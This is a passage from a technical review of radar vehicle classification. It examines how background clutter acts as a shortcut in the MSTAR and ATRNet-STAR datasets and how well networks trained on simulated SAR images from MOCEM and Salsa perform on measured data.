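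In eight networks trained on MSTAR, the clutter's share of the contribution to the classification ranged from 27% to almost 50%. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share and the highest test accuracy, and the vehicle's share was only 27%. In A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, the vehicle's contribution was negative for the four vehicle types with the lowest signal-to-clutter ratios, which means that covering one of those vehicles with noise helped the network classify it correctly.

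Li and colleagues then tested whether the signal-to-clutter ratio was responsible. For each image, they drew a new ratio at random between 11 and 14 decibels and rescaled the clutter to match. A typical ZSU-23/4 image has a ratio of 16.7 decibels, so a new ratio of 12.5 makes its clutter about 1.6 times as bright. For a BTR70 image at 9.3 decibels, the same new ratio dims the clutter by about 30%. The ratio then no longer indicates the vehicle type, but the texture of the ground does not change.

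| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clutter share, original | Clutter share, ratios equalised | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, ratios equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 6.6% | 95.7% | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 11.2% | 97.2% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 24.2% | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3% | 23.9% | 93.1% | 83.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 22.5% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
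| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39.4% | 36.9% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 36.3% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 45.3% | 98.2% | 95.2% |

The clutter share fell sharply in the two smallest networks but barely changed in the three largest. Li and colleagues conclude that large networks can also memorise the texture of the ground. That is plausible, but the networks differ greatly in design as well as size, and the four largest started from weights trained on photographs.

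The equalising test also removes information that a developer might want a network to use, because a vehicle's brightness relative to the ground depends partly on the vehicle. Li and colleagues measured how much more two regions add to the class score together than separately. In A-ConvNet, the extra contribution was 4.5 points for vehicle and clutter, compared with 1.6 for vehicle and shadow. Equalising the ratios cut the first figure to 0.7. This is consistent with the network comparing the vehicle with the ground, so some of its 36% clutter share may reflect a real property of the vehicle. Replacing regions with noise also produces unfamiliar images, as blacking them out does.

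### Training a network without the vehicle

Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of image, so that no network was tested on a kind it had not seen in training. Each was a ConvNeXt-Small pretrained on photographs. One was trained and tested on whole chips, a second on chips with a square centred on the vehicle set to zero, and a third on chips with everything outside that square set to zero. Shaya repeated every run with three random seeds, and the standard deviations in the main comparisons were at most 1.3 percentage points.

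A mask that followed each vehicle's outline could give away the class, since a long hole in the image would suggest a truck, so Shaya used a square of the same size for every chip. In ATRNet-STAR, the newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, the vehicles are off-centre, so the square's position could still give away the class. To check this, Shaya gave a fourth network only the map of hidden and visible pixels, with no radar data.

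Shaya also rescaled the brightness of each masked chip using only its visible pixels. When a chip is scaled to its brightest points, a bright vehicle makes the ground darker, so a network could infer something about the hidden vehicle from the ground's brightness. Rescaling also removes most differences in overall ground brightness between chips, so the background-only network has to rely mainly on the ground's pattern.

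| Test | Whole chip | Background only | Vehicle square only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out chips from the training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the background-only network scored 73.3% using only a frame 16 pixels wide around a black square of 96 by 96 pixels. It scored 74.9% with a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels, which leaves much more of the nearby ground visible. The useful pattern evidently extends far from the vehicle, since the larger square should have removed much more of the information if most of it came from bounces between vehicle and ground. A small network trained from scratch still scored 61.8% on the 16-pixel frame, so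 the effect does not depend on a large network or on weights pretrained on photographs.

These figures are far higher than the 23% that Belloni and colleagues obtained from clutter alone, because the experiments measure different things. Belloni and colleagues measured how one trained network responds when the vehicle is removed, while Shaya measured how much information about the class the background contains for a network given nothing else. A network trained on whole chips may use all, some or very little of that information.

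A network does not need the background to classify MSTAR vehicles. The vehicle square alone gave 98.5% accuracy, so the rest of the chip added at most 0.6 percentage points. The square still contains some grass, but Heiligers and Huizing obtained 97.2% with masks that followed the vehicle. The high clutter shares that Li and colleagues found suggest that networks trained in the ordinary way use the background anyway.

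### A newer dataset and a change of scene

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR partly to avoid MSTAR's uniform grass backgrounds. They recorded vehicles in a city, at a factory, on sandstone, in woodland and on bare soil, and cut out the chips with random offsets so that the vehicles would not be centred. A network trained and tested with the vehicles masked out still identified 63.3% of the test chips on the random split. Mask position alone gave only 5.2%, so it explains little of this result.

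The type of scene cannot explain the background-only network's accuracy either. A network that used only the scene type would score about 3%, because although only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear in woodland and on bare soil, those two scenes supply less than a tenth of the images. The background-only network must have used something much more specific, such as the patch of ground where a particular vehicle stood. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time and cost kept them from moving the vehicles often.

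The random split makes such a patch especially easy to use. Because it assigns individual chips to training or testing, a test chip can have a near-duplicate in the training set that shows the same vehicle on the same spot from a neighbouring angle. The background-only score would probably be lower if the split kept whole recordings together.

The masking may also have left part of a vehicle's shadow visible. ATRNet-STAR images have a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 m. If a pixel covers about that much ground, the 80-pixel square reaches 5 to 6 m from the vehicle's centre. At a depression angle of 15°, a truck 3 m tall casts a shadow 3/tan 15° = 11 m long, which would extend well outside the square and indicate the truck's height. Shaya does not test this.

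The official scene-change split is a harder test. Networks train on sandstone and bare soil, then classify vehicles in the city, at the factory and in woodland. The background-only network fell from 75.6% on held-out chips from its training scenes to 6.9% on the new ones, barely above the mask-position score. Whatever it had learned belonged almost entirely to the old scenes. (This also limits how much visible shadow could have helped, although buildings and trees obscure many shadows in the new scenes.)

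Shaya's whole-chip network scored 22.8% in the new scenes and the vehicle-square network 30.8%. The vehicle-square network did better in all three scenes despite having less information, and Shaya concludes that the background misled the whole-chip network. Some of the difference may have another cause. The new scenes have buildings and trees beside the vehicles, which could disturb even a network that had never relied on the background, because it had not met them in training. Masking removes these objects too. Testing each vehicle on ground that appeared behind a different vehicle in training would separate the two explanations. Shaya cites an MSTAR experiment by Geng and colleagues in which swapping the test clutter cut accuracy to 50–60%, which suggests that reliance on the background is at least part of the cause.

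Most of the loss remains without the surrounding background. The vehicle-square network fell by 64 points between old and new scenes, compared with 74 for the whole-chip network. Some of those 64 points may still come from a background shortcut, because the median box around a vehicle covers only about a third of the square. The rest would come from mismatches that no mask can remove, such as when trees and buildings block the radar's view of the vehicle or add their own echoes on top of it.

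Liu and colleagues' benchmark also suggests that directing a network towards the vehicle helps. SARATR-X and ConvNeXt led on the random split with 96.4% and 96.0%, but scored only 19.5% and 16.5% in the new scenes. HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle as well as classify it, did best in the new scenes with 33.6%, despite reaching only 89.1% on the random split. Its design also differs from the others in other ways, so the outlining may not explain all of its advantage.

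### Pretraining on radar images

SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network that first learns general features from many images and is then adapted to a particular task. It learned from about 180,000 SAR images by predicting hidden parts of them. It might therefore depend less on the background than a network first trained on photographs.

Shaya found that SARATR-X and ConvNeXt-Small scored almost the same on whole chips in both datasets, but SARATR-X scored higher on the background alone. It scored 79.2% on MSTAR, against 73.3% for ConvNeXt-Small, and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, against 63.3%, and it led in every seed. This shows that SARATR-X extracts more from the background when it has nothing else, though Shaya describes it as a greater reliance on the background. When the scene changed, SARATR-X's accuracy was 16.8% on whole chips and 26.1% on the vehicle square, which is some evidence that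 it also uses the background when the vehicle is visible.

Shaya suggests that predicting hidden parts of radar images teaches a network a lot about terrain texture, but did not test this. The comparison covers one foundation model and one way of adapting it. Shaya also enlarged the chips from 128 to 224 pixels to suit SARATR-X and did not tune either network's settings.

All the masking experiments are also limited because they use only the brightness of the echo. They discard its phase, even though phase may help separate vehicles from clutter. Shaya also capped the ATRNet-STAR training set for the random split at 800 chips per type, which helps explain why the whole-chip network scored 90.8%, while Liu and colleagues reached 96.0% with the same family of networks.

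### When the viewing angle becomes a cue

Shaya's last experiment involves a different unintended cue and is relevant to developers who have data for some vehicles and not for others. Shaya trained a network on ATRNet-STAR chips from two depression angles and tested it at the second. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had training chips from both angles. The other ten had the same total number of chips per type, but only from the first angle. Shaya ran the experiment four times with a different ten each time, so that every type was in the group of ten once.

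When the training angle was 15° and the test angle 60°, accuracy on the ten incomplete types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% in the earlier experiment, where no type had training chips at 60°. Adding 60° chips of the other thirty types therefore made these ten harder to recognise. Of the network's wrong answers on the ten, 98% were one of the thirty complete types, compared with the 77% expected if errors were spread evenly. The network had apparently learned to classify any chip that looks like 60° as one of the types it was trained on at that angle.

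The harm was smaller when the gap between the angles was smaller. Accuracy on the incomplete types fell from 41.0% to 28.7% at a gap of 30°, and only from 71.0% to 68.6% at 15°. Overall accuracy would not reveal the harm even in the worst case, a gap of 60°. The complete types scored 68.6% at that gap, so the average over all 40 types was about 54%, more than double the score when every type lacked that angle.

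The SAMPLE experiment with seven measured and three simulated types produced the same pattern of errors, except that the errors followed the source of the image instead of the angle. Filling the gap at 60° with simulated chips of the ten missing types would remove the angle cue but could create a source cue.

### What a simulator does to the link

A simulator lets the developer control the ground, which the makers of MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR could do only in part. If the developer picks the ground for every image at random from the same collection, whatever the vehicle, the ground alone cannot predict the class in the training data. A developer can do the same by inserting vehicles into recorded backgrounds. The classifier may still do poorly in a new scene, where the vehicle's own echo may also change.

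Generated data can also copy the link between vehicle and background. A generative model trained on whole MSTAR chips learns the ground along with the vehicle, so a faithful model would reproduce the BTR70's grass in its BTR70 images. A physics simulator can copy the link too if the developer adjusts the clutter for each vehicle to match the measured images, because this reproduces the ranking of signal-to-clutter ratios across vehicles. Synthetic data that matches MSTAR more closely would therefore preserve more of its shortcut.

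Making simulated scenes more realistic can also introduce a correlation between background and vehicle class that no measured dataset contained. If a developer places simulated lorries in factory yards and simulated cars on city streets, the setting predicts the class. The same happens if the developer renders each vehicle once on its own patch of artificial ground and computes hundreds of viewing angles from that scene.

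The clutter in MSTAR also complicates comparisons between measured and simulated training data. A network trained on the measured images can use the familiar grass in the test set, so it may score higher than a network trained on simulated vehicles over random ground, even if both have learned the vehicles equally well. Some of the synthetic-to-measured gap on MSTAR could therefore come from losing this shortcut. The vehicle-square score of 98.5% suggests that the loss can be small for a network that learns the vehicles thoroughly, but it may be larger for other networks. Equalising the signal-to-clutter ratios lowered the scores of Li and colleagues' eight networks by 3 to 15 percentage points, although the researchers attribute this drop to the new differences in clutter between the training and test images.

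## Vehicle classifiers trained on simulated radar images

In 2022, a standard network trained only on simulated images of the ten MSTAR vehicles recognised 24% of the measured test images. By 2026, networks trained only on simulated images of the same ten types recognised 87%. Changes in training account for more of this improvement than better physics in the simulator does. The relative size of these two contributions is the best available evidence on whether the synthetic-to-measured gap comes from what a simulator leaves out or from what a network learns.

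### From a 3D model to an echo

Both results come from simulators made by the French company Scalian DS. MOCEM, which Scalian has developed for the French defence ministry for more than twenty years, represents a vehicle as a list of scattering centres. Salsa, the newer simulator, uses ray tracing.

Either way, the developer starts with a 3D model, a mesh of flat facets. The Scalian team took one off-the-shelf model from the internet for each MSTAR type, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* lists where the models differ from photographs of the real vehicles. The ZIL131 truck is 40 cm too long, more than the radar's resolution of about 30 cm, and it has no rear bumper or front winch. The D7 bulldozer's blade is raised, although the real one was on the ground. The BTR60's rear spoilers are too high, so they form a corner that returns an echo in the simulated images but not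 in the measured ones. The team accepted these errors because developers rarely know the exact state of the vehicles they will meet in the field.

Like the turret angles in the earlier example, the false corner on the BTR60 predicts the class in training, because no other vehicle's 3D model has it.

The developer then assigns each facet a material with a reflectivity, a roughness and a dielectric constant, which affects how much of the wave the surface reflects. The materials are generic, and a mistake in assigning them also affects only one vehicle class. For example, the real ZSU-23/4 carried a log at the back, but the team gave the simulated log the properties of metal.

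Solving the equations for radio waves exactly would take too long for thousands of images, so both simulators treat the wave as rays that bounce as light does from a mirror, then calculate the field that the last surface sends back. MOCEM searches the mesh for arrangements that usually dominate an echo: rough surfaces, flat plates, and corners made of two or three plates. It has a formula for each, follows up to three bounces, and leaves everything else out of the image. Salsa sends a dense grid of rays at the model and adds up whatever returns, without searching for particular arrangements. In the experiments below, it follows up to five bounces.

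Neither simulator computed diffraction, the bending of waves around edges, in the team's configuration. MOCEM models a vehicle as a set of ideal plates and corners. A network could learn the brightness ratios between these parts, but stowed equipment or a dented panel would change those ratios on a real vehicle.

Simulated images can lose some fine detail without greatly reducing a classifier's accuracy on measured images. In 2026, Camus and colleagues varied the area that each Salsa ray represents and trained networks on the resulting images. Accuracy on measured MSTAR images was 85% with one ray per square centimetre and 79.5% with one per 100 square centimetres, even though the signatures had visibly deteriorated. It fell to 42% with one ray per 1,000 square centimetres, the area of a square about 32 cm wide.

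### From an echo to an image

The ground affects the simulation in two ways, the first of which is through waves that bounce between it and the vehicle. Real soil scatters waves in many directions, but perfectly flat simulated ground reflects them like a mirror, so these bounces come back too strong and over too narrow a range of angles. Their pattern depends on the shape of the hull, so they are a real cue to the type of vehicle, but the flat ground exaggerates it. Salsa can replace the flat ground with a mesh of random bumps.

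The simulators then place the echoes on a grid. To save time, they use a single antenna position, which leaves out effects such as shadows that change gradually as the radar flies past and blurring from imperfect focusing. The result is a noise-free "source image" in which every scatterer is a perfect point.

The software imitates a particular radar by spreading each point into a small spot with fainter sidelobes, at that radar's resolution. Early versions placed every scatterer in the centre of a pixel. Real scatterers fall anywhere within a pixel, which changes the shape of the spot, so a network could learn a regularity that no radar produces. The team later computed the points on a finer grid and then shrank the image, and credits this change with a gain of about 4 percentage points.

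The last step adds the receiver's thermal noise and the clutter, which is the second way the ground affects the simulated image. The developer chooses the clutter's average brightness and the spread of its values. Simulated clutter usually has the same statistics across the whole image, with no tracks, bushes or wetter patches.

Clutter can predict the class even if the developer uses the same clutter settings for every vehicle, because rescaling makes the ground darker around a bright vehicle. The simulated ground always starts at the same brightness, so its final shade accurately indicates how bright the vehicle's brightest point is, including any error caused by the 3D model. The relation would be much weaker on real ground, which varies in brightness. No published experiment appears to have tested for this cue.

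### SAMPLE and the 95% result

SAMPLE, the Air Force dataset introduced earlier, instead uses 3D models that its makers matched to photographs taken while the radar was recording, according to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*. This removes most differences in shape and equipment, so researchers can study the remaining differences between simulated and measured images, such as the uniform simulated ground. Five of SAMPLE's ten vehicle types are also in MSTAR's standard ten.

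That makes SAMPLE a good controlled experiment, but researchers also began using it to test how well synthetic training works. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained networks only on its simulated images and reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured ones. They added random noise to the images, used dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and one other technique, and averaged the predictions of several networks.

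*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* tested how much this success depended on the close match. Its first test modified SAMPLE by returning the measured vehicles to their original, slightly off-centre positions and adding measured images of other individual T72s and BMP2s, whose equipment differed from the 3D models. The models used for 75% of the simulated training images still matched the measured vehicles, and the viewing angles stayed within SAMPLE's narrow range. In a second, harder test, the team trained the same kinds of network on MOCEM images made from the off-the-shelf models and tested them on MSTAR images showing the vehicles from all sides.

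The table gives the accuracy of single ResNet18 networks on measured images. "Shifts" means random shifts of each simulated image by up to five pixels in each direction during training.

| Training technique | Original SAMPLE | Modified SAMPLE | Modified SAMPLE, shifts | MOCEM to MSTAR, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 33.6% | 38.5% | 43.1% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.3% | 46.9% | 56.3% | 30.0% |
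| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 39.7% | 47.8% | 54.5% |
| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 89.5% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 36.9% |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.1% | 47.9% | 54.8% | 31.4% |

(Label smoothing trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class.)

The best score for a single network fell from 91% to 66% on the modified test. Later papers compare the 66% with the original 95%, but the 95% came from averaging several networks.

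The vehicle's position in the image explains much of this result. SAMPLE's makers aligned each test image with its simulated partner, which in effect uses the correct label, because the partner shows the same type of vehicle. Exact alignment also lets a network identify a T72 by a bright point at one particular pixel. Random shifts, combined with adversarial training, noise and dropout, recovered 19 of the 42 points lost on the modified test.

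The matched 3D models further inflated the result because a network could rely on details it shared with the test vehicle, such as the position of one fuel drum or the angle of one turret. SAMPLE also covers only azimuths from 10° to 80°, which excludes views straight at the nose, side or tail. Those views may be the hardest to classify.

The table also shows that researchers drew wrong conclusions from the favourable setting about which techniques work. Noise and dropout raised scores by 24 points on the original SAMPLE but lowered them by 13 when the 3D models were less exact. A developer could not have noticed this drop during training, because every network converged well on the simulated images.

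Networks trained on measured images also do worse on individual vehicles that were not in the training data. The same team trained networks on measured MSTAR images that included only one T72 and one BMP2. Recall for the T72 averaged 93% on the same individual and 72% on others, and for the BMP2 it fell from 80% to 68%. Differences in equipment may explain this, but the individual vehicles probably also stood on different patches of grass, so some of the loss could come from the background shortcut in MSTAR. Either way, the 99% that networks reach with measured training data is too high a standard for judging simulated data.

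### Changing only the simulator

Most studies of simulated training data use different 3D models, materials, networks and test images, so their results can't be used to compare simulators. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) changed only the simulator. They used MOCEM and Salsa to produce images of the ten MSTAR vehicles at three depression angles and every half degree of azimuth. Networks trained on the MOCEM images reached 80.58% accuracy on measured MSTAR images, and those trained on the Salsa images reached 86.35%.

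Both simulators used 3D models with the same errors, so those errors alone cannot explain the difference of 5.77 points, or about 185 test images. The difference must come from how the simulators turn a shape into an echo, including how they treat rough surfaces. Camus and colleagues report that people find it hard to tell the simulated images from the measured ones without labels, and that neither simulator is closer to the measured signature on every part of a vehicle.

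They therefore trained networks on both sets together, expecting the errors of one simulator to offset those of the other. Accuracy rose to 87.91%. The combined set also had twice as many images, and they do not report a run with twice as many Salsa images, so the extra 1.6 points may not come from mixing simulators as such. (A fifth of the T72s came out as T62s, a very similar tank. Counting the two as one class raises accuracy to 92.14%.)

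The team reports similar results from a blind test with other vehicles and another radar, in which the people who produced the training data had never seen the test images. This makes it less likely that they had unknowingly tuned the simulation to MSTAR.

### Changing only the ground

In 2026, Camus and colleagues isolated the effect of radar bounces between vehicle and ground. They generated the same 21,600 Salsa images with no ground bounces, with flat ground, and with each of nine rough surfaces, then trained three networks on each set. In the table, height is the standard deviation of the surface's height, and correlation length is roughly the distance at which the heights of two points become unrelated.

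| Simulated ground | Height | Correlation length | Accuracy on measured MSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ground bounces | – | – | 77.93% |
| Flat | 0 | – | 79.43% |
| Smooth, like tarmac | 0.4 cm | 12 cm | 84.47% |
| Short grass | 0.8 cm | 12 cm | 85.45% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 1.2 cm | 12 cm | 86.42% |
| Gently undulating | 1 cm | 30 cm | 82.34% |
| Rolling | 2 cm | 30 cm | 83.36% |
| Moderately rugged | 3 cm | 30 cm | 85.08% |
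| Strongly undulating | 4.5 cm | 30 cm | 85.58% |
| Highly rugged | 6 cm | 30 cm | 85.53% |
| Extremely rough | 8 cm | 30 cm | 85.93% |

The results span 8.5 points. Adding flat ground accounts for only 1.5 of them, and making the ground rough accounts for the other 7. Whether the soil was wet or dry made little difference.

Camus and colleagues conclude that the simulated roughness should match the real ground, but their results fit at least as well with the explanation that roughness helps mainly by breaking up the mirror-like bounces, whether or not it resembles the real ground. At each correlation length, accuracy generally rises as the bumps get higher, and the most extreme surface, which can hardly resemble MSTAR's grass, gives accuracy within half a point of the best. If this explanation is right, part of the gain comes from removing an exaggerated cue rather than from more realistic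 physics.

A developer seldom knows what ground a vehicle will stand on, so the team also trained networks on all nine surfaces, choosing one at random each time an image was used. Single networks averaged 86.5%, about the same as with the best single surface and 1.6 points above the average for the nine surfaces used separately. Averaging the predictions of five networks raised this to 87%, so Salsa alone, with varied ground, came within a point of the two simulators combined.

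To test whether these networks would work on new ground, the team simulated the MSTAR test set nine times, with new examples of each type of surface. It also made the test images slightly harder to classify, to approximate the difference between simulated and measured images. The networks trained on varied ground averaged 93.59%. Networks trained on one surface type scored 93.02% on that type and about 3.7 points lower on the others.

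This is good evidence that varied ground protects against a change of ground. But field accuracy can't be inferred from the 93.59%, which is 6 to 7 points higher than the same method reached on measured images. The test vehicles came from the same 3D models and simulator as the training vehicles, so a network that had learned to recognize the BTR60 by its false corner would have benefited from it here too. Altering the images lowers the score without removing such cues.

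### Domain randomization and adversarial training

The networks in these two studies were trained with ADASCA, a method that Scalian designed for simulated images. It includes the domain randomization described earlier. The 2022 version varied the resolution from about 0.2 to 0.35 m, the clutter brightness over a range of 15 decibels and the thermal noise over a range of 10 decibels. It also shifted the vehicle by up to five pixels and deleted half of the vehicle's brightest points at random. This approach assumes that the true settings lie within these ranges and that the vehicles can still be told apart despite the variation. It doesn't correct errors in features that the developer didn't think to vary, such as a spoiler that is too high in the vehicle model.

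ADASCA's other main component is adversarial training. For each image x, the software calculates the gradient g, which gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels would increase the network's error fastest. It then takes one step in that direction,

x′ = x + ε g/‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and ε sets the size of the step. The network trains on x′ with the correct label, so it can no longer depend on details that a small change would overturn.

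This assumes that the cues that fail on measured images are also fragile, but an artefact may not be. In the earlier example of simulated drones and measured birds, the classes were 1 unit apart on the physical cue and 3 units apart on the artefact. If an attack can move each feature by 0.5, moving both classes towards each other closes the gap on the physical cue but leaves 2 units on the artefact. Adversarial training would therefore push the classifier further towards the artefact. If the limit is instead on the total change, as in ADASCA, the best linear classifier would weight the two cues exactly as before.

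*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* measured what each component contributed, using the same MOCEM images throughout.

| Training on MOCEM images | Accuracy on measured MSTAR |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 23.5% |
| with random shifts | 43.1% |
| with the rest of the domain randomization | 50.5% |
| with adversarial training | 66.7% |
| with a larger network, DenseNet121 | 73.4% |
| with predictions averaged over ten networks and 20 shifted copies of each image | 75.3% |

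The first two rows required a fixed brightness for the ground clutter, and they show results for the best choice, which was close to the true level in MSTAR. With clutter 5 decibels darker and the same simulated vehicle, the network trained with random shifts scored 25.5% instead of 43.1%. That drop is larger than the gain from switching from MOCEM to Salsa. With domain randomization, the developer doesn't have to guess this setting.

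### Randomising the clutter or suppressing it

*Soft Segmented Randomization* changes finished simulated images, so it doesn't need access to the simulator. It fits three bell curves to the brightness values of each image. The two darker curves mostly cover clutter and shadow, and the brightest covers the points on the vehicle that reflect radar strongly. After adding noise, it multiplies the mean of each darker curve by a random factor between 0.4 and 1.6 and the standard deviation by one between 0.6 and 1.4, leaving the brightest curve unchanged. It then adjusts the pixels to fit the new curves.

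The method assumes that only a vehicle's brightest points are simulated reliably. The software separates the vehicle from the ground by brightness, without outlining the vehicle, so dim parts of the vehicle change along with the ground.

On SAMPLE, this raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on simulated images from 52.5% to 94.7%. The seven other networks improved by 15 to 57 percentage points. A simpler combination of noise and ordinary contrast adjustment achieved much of the gain, bringing ResNet18 to 90.3%.

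The researchers also tried cutting the vehicle out along a sharp outline and changing the clutter separately. ResNet18 then scored below 80%. They attribute this to the unnatural edges left around each vehicle, which would mean the remedy itself introduces artefacts, but they did not test the effect of the edges separately.

The team also tested the method where there was no gap between simulation and measurement to close, by training and testing on measured MSTAR images, with only 36 training images per type. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 81.5% to 92.8%, and MobileNet v2's from 42.5% to 91.5%. Randomising the clutter evidently helps networks with few training images, so the gain on SAMPLE, which had 806 training images, cannot be due entirely to removing simulator artefacts.

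*IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) suppresses clutter inside the network. During training, the network receives masks of the vehicle and its shadow and learns to find these regions on its own. It multiplies its internal feature maps by an attention map that is high in those regions and low elsewhere.

A second part of IRASNet tries to make simulated and altered images indistinguishable. A small classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell from the features whether an image is an original simulation or an augmented copy, and the weights θ that produce the features follow the update

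θ ← θ − μ (∂L_class/∂θ − λ ∂L_source/∂θ)

Here L_class is the error in naming the vehicle, L_source is the discriminator's error, μ is the step size and λ sets the balance between the two errors. Because of the minus sign inside the brackets, training lowers L_class while raising L_source. Training uses no measured images, so the method relies on the assumption that features that stay the same between a simulated image and its augmented copy will also stay the same between simulated and measured images.

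IRASNet reached 97.4% on measured SAMPLE images at a new depression angle, compared with 96.3% for a ResNet18 trained on the same augmented data. With the same angles in training and testing, it scored 96.7%, and the best of the other networks scored 93.8%. These are modest gains over ordinary networks with good augmentation. Like the results for *Soft Segmented Randomization*, they come from SAMPLE and share the advantages that inflated the 2021 result.

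When Jang and colleagues removed the clutter before training a ResNet, leaving only the vehicle and shadow, its accuracy on measured images fell from 93.8% to 70.1%, while its accuracy on simulated images stayed above 99.8%. They attribute the drop to the software that outlines the vehicle and shadow, which can miss parts of the vehicle when a measured image has low contrast. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the network needed the clutter.

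### Do these networks rely on clutter?

Jang and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates a Shapley value for every pixel, to compare four networks trained on simulated SAMPLE images and augmented copies of them. DANN has a discriminator like IRASNet's but nothing to suppress clutter. CFA learns to give a vehicle the same features on different backgrounds, and HDANet learns to outline the vehicle. For each network, the table gives the clutter's share of the SHAP values on measured images and the accuracy on three test sets. For the second test set, the researchers pasted the measured vehicles onto other measured clutter, and for the third, they brightened the original clutter by 3 decibels, or about 1.4 times.

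| Network | Clutter share | Measured SAMPLE | New clutter | Brighter clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 36% | 91.5% | 86.5% | 64.5% |
| CFA | 28% | 86.2% | 84.7% | 45.1% |
| HDANet | 20% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 62.5% |
| IRASNet | 6% | 96.0% | 93.4% | 70.4% |

DANN has the largest clutter share, and its accuracy falls the most when the clutter changes, by 5 points, which supports the view that it uses clutter. But a smaller clutter share does not reliably bring higher accuracy. DANN is more accurate than both CFA and HDANet on the measured images, so reliance on clutter can't be the main reason for those two models' errors.

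Brighter clutter lowered every network's accuracy by at least 25 points, including that of IRASNet, with its share of 6%. This looks more like a mismatch than a shortcut, because even a network that relies only on the vehicle will do worse when the ground is bright enough to hide the vehicle's weaker reflections and reduce the contrast around its shadow.

### Shortcut or missing physics

In the 2022 experiments, random shifts, domain randomization and adversarial training raised the same ResNet18's accuracy on measured images from 23.5% to 66.7%. The MOCEM simulations stayed the same, so physics missing from the simulated vehicle's echo cannot explain those roughly 43 points of the accuracy gap.

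Most of the 43 points probably weren't lost to shortcuts either. Random shifts recovered 19.5 of them, but every type of vehicle had been centred in the same way, so position could not predict the class. The rest of the domain randomization added 7.4 points, mainly by varying settings that were also the same for every type. Both gains are better explained by reducing mismatches between simulated and real images. The 16 points from adversarial training are harder to attribute. They show that the network had relied on fragile details of the simulated images, but those details could have been either traces of the simulator or real features of the vehicles that the simulator had drawn too sharply.

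Changes to the simulation explain much of the later progress. Modeling ground bounces and roughness added up to 8.5 points, and switching from MOCEM to Salsa added 5.8 points. These gains overlap because the two simulators treat rough surfaces differently, so summing them would count some of the same physics twice.

Errors in the 3D models remain the most likely source of a true shortcut, because each error affects only one class, but the evidence is limited and mixed. In 2022, networks recognised only 59% of BTR60s, the type with the false corner. They did even worse on the BRDM2, which had no listed error, and recognised 82% of D7s despite the wrong blade. By 2025, recall for all three was close to 90% or higher, again with off-the-shelf 3D models. A better simulator would still reproduce the BTR60's false corner, so the improvement suggests that the corner was not the main problem.

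The published results therefore show large losses from mismatched settings and smaller ones from missing physics, but there is no reliable estimate of the share due to shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues still list aligning simulated and measured data as future work.

A useful next experiment, which would need no measured images, would be to obtain two independently made 3D models of each vehicle, train a network on one set and test it on the other in the same simulator. The physics, clutter and sensor would be identical, so a sharp fall in accuracy would mean that the network had learned details of particular models. In *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) took a step in this direction by randomly moving the corner points of a 3D model before simulating its images. Their target was SLICY, a test object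 built from simple reflectors. Effects are easier to interpret on SLICY, but it is much simpler than a tank. Camus and colleagues plan to vary real vehicles by turning their turrets and removing their fuel tanks, which would stop a network from relying on either.

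## Telling apart near-identical signatures: drones, birds, tanks and decoys

A small drone and a bird can be the same size and fly at the same height and speed. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) notes that their echoes can also be equally strong. The clearest physical difference is that a drone has spinning blades and a bird has flapping wings. Whether a radar can detect this difference depends on the length of the blades, the wavelength and the distance to the target. If it can't, a classifier has little physical evidence to learn from and is more likely to rely on traces of how the data were made.

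### Echoes from blades and wings

White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023), in *Urban Bird-Drone Classification with Synthetic Micro-Doppler Spectrograms*, simulate a drone's rotors with a model that engineers first developed for helicopters. It treats each blade as a thin wire of length L that turns around a hub at range R. A point at distance l along the blade lies at range R + l cos φ, where φ is the angle between the blade and the line of sight. Adding up the echoes of all the points from hub to tip gives

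blade echo = L × exp[−j (4π/λ)(R + (L/2) cos φ)] × sinc[(2πL/λ) cos φ]

where j is √−1 and sinc(x) means sin(x)/x. The exponential gives the phase of the echo, which changes as the middle of the blade moves towards the radar and away again. The sinc term gives the strength. It peaks when the blade is at right angles to the line of sight, because every point on the blade is then equally far from the radar and the echoes reinforce each other. For blade number b of a rotor with B blades, φ = Ωt + 2πb/B, where Ω is the rotation rate in radians per second. The echo of the whole set of rotors is the sum over all their blades.

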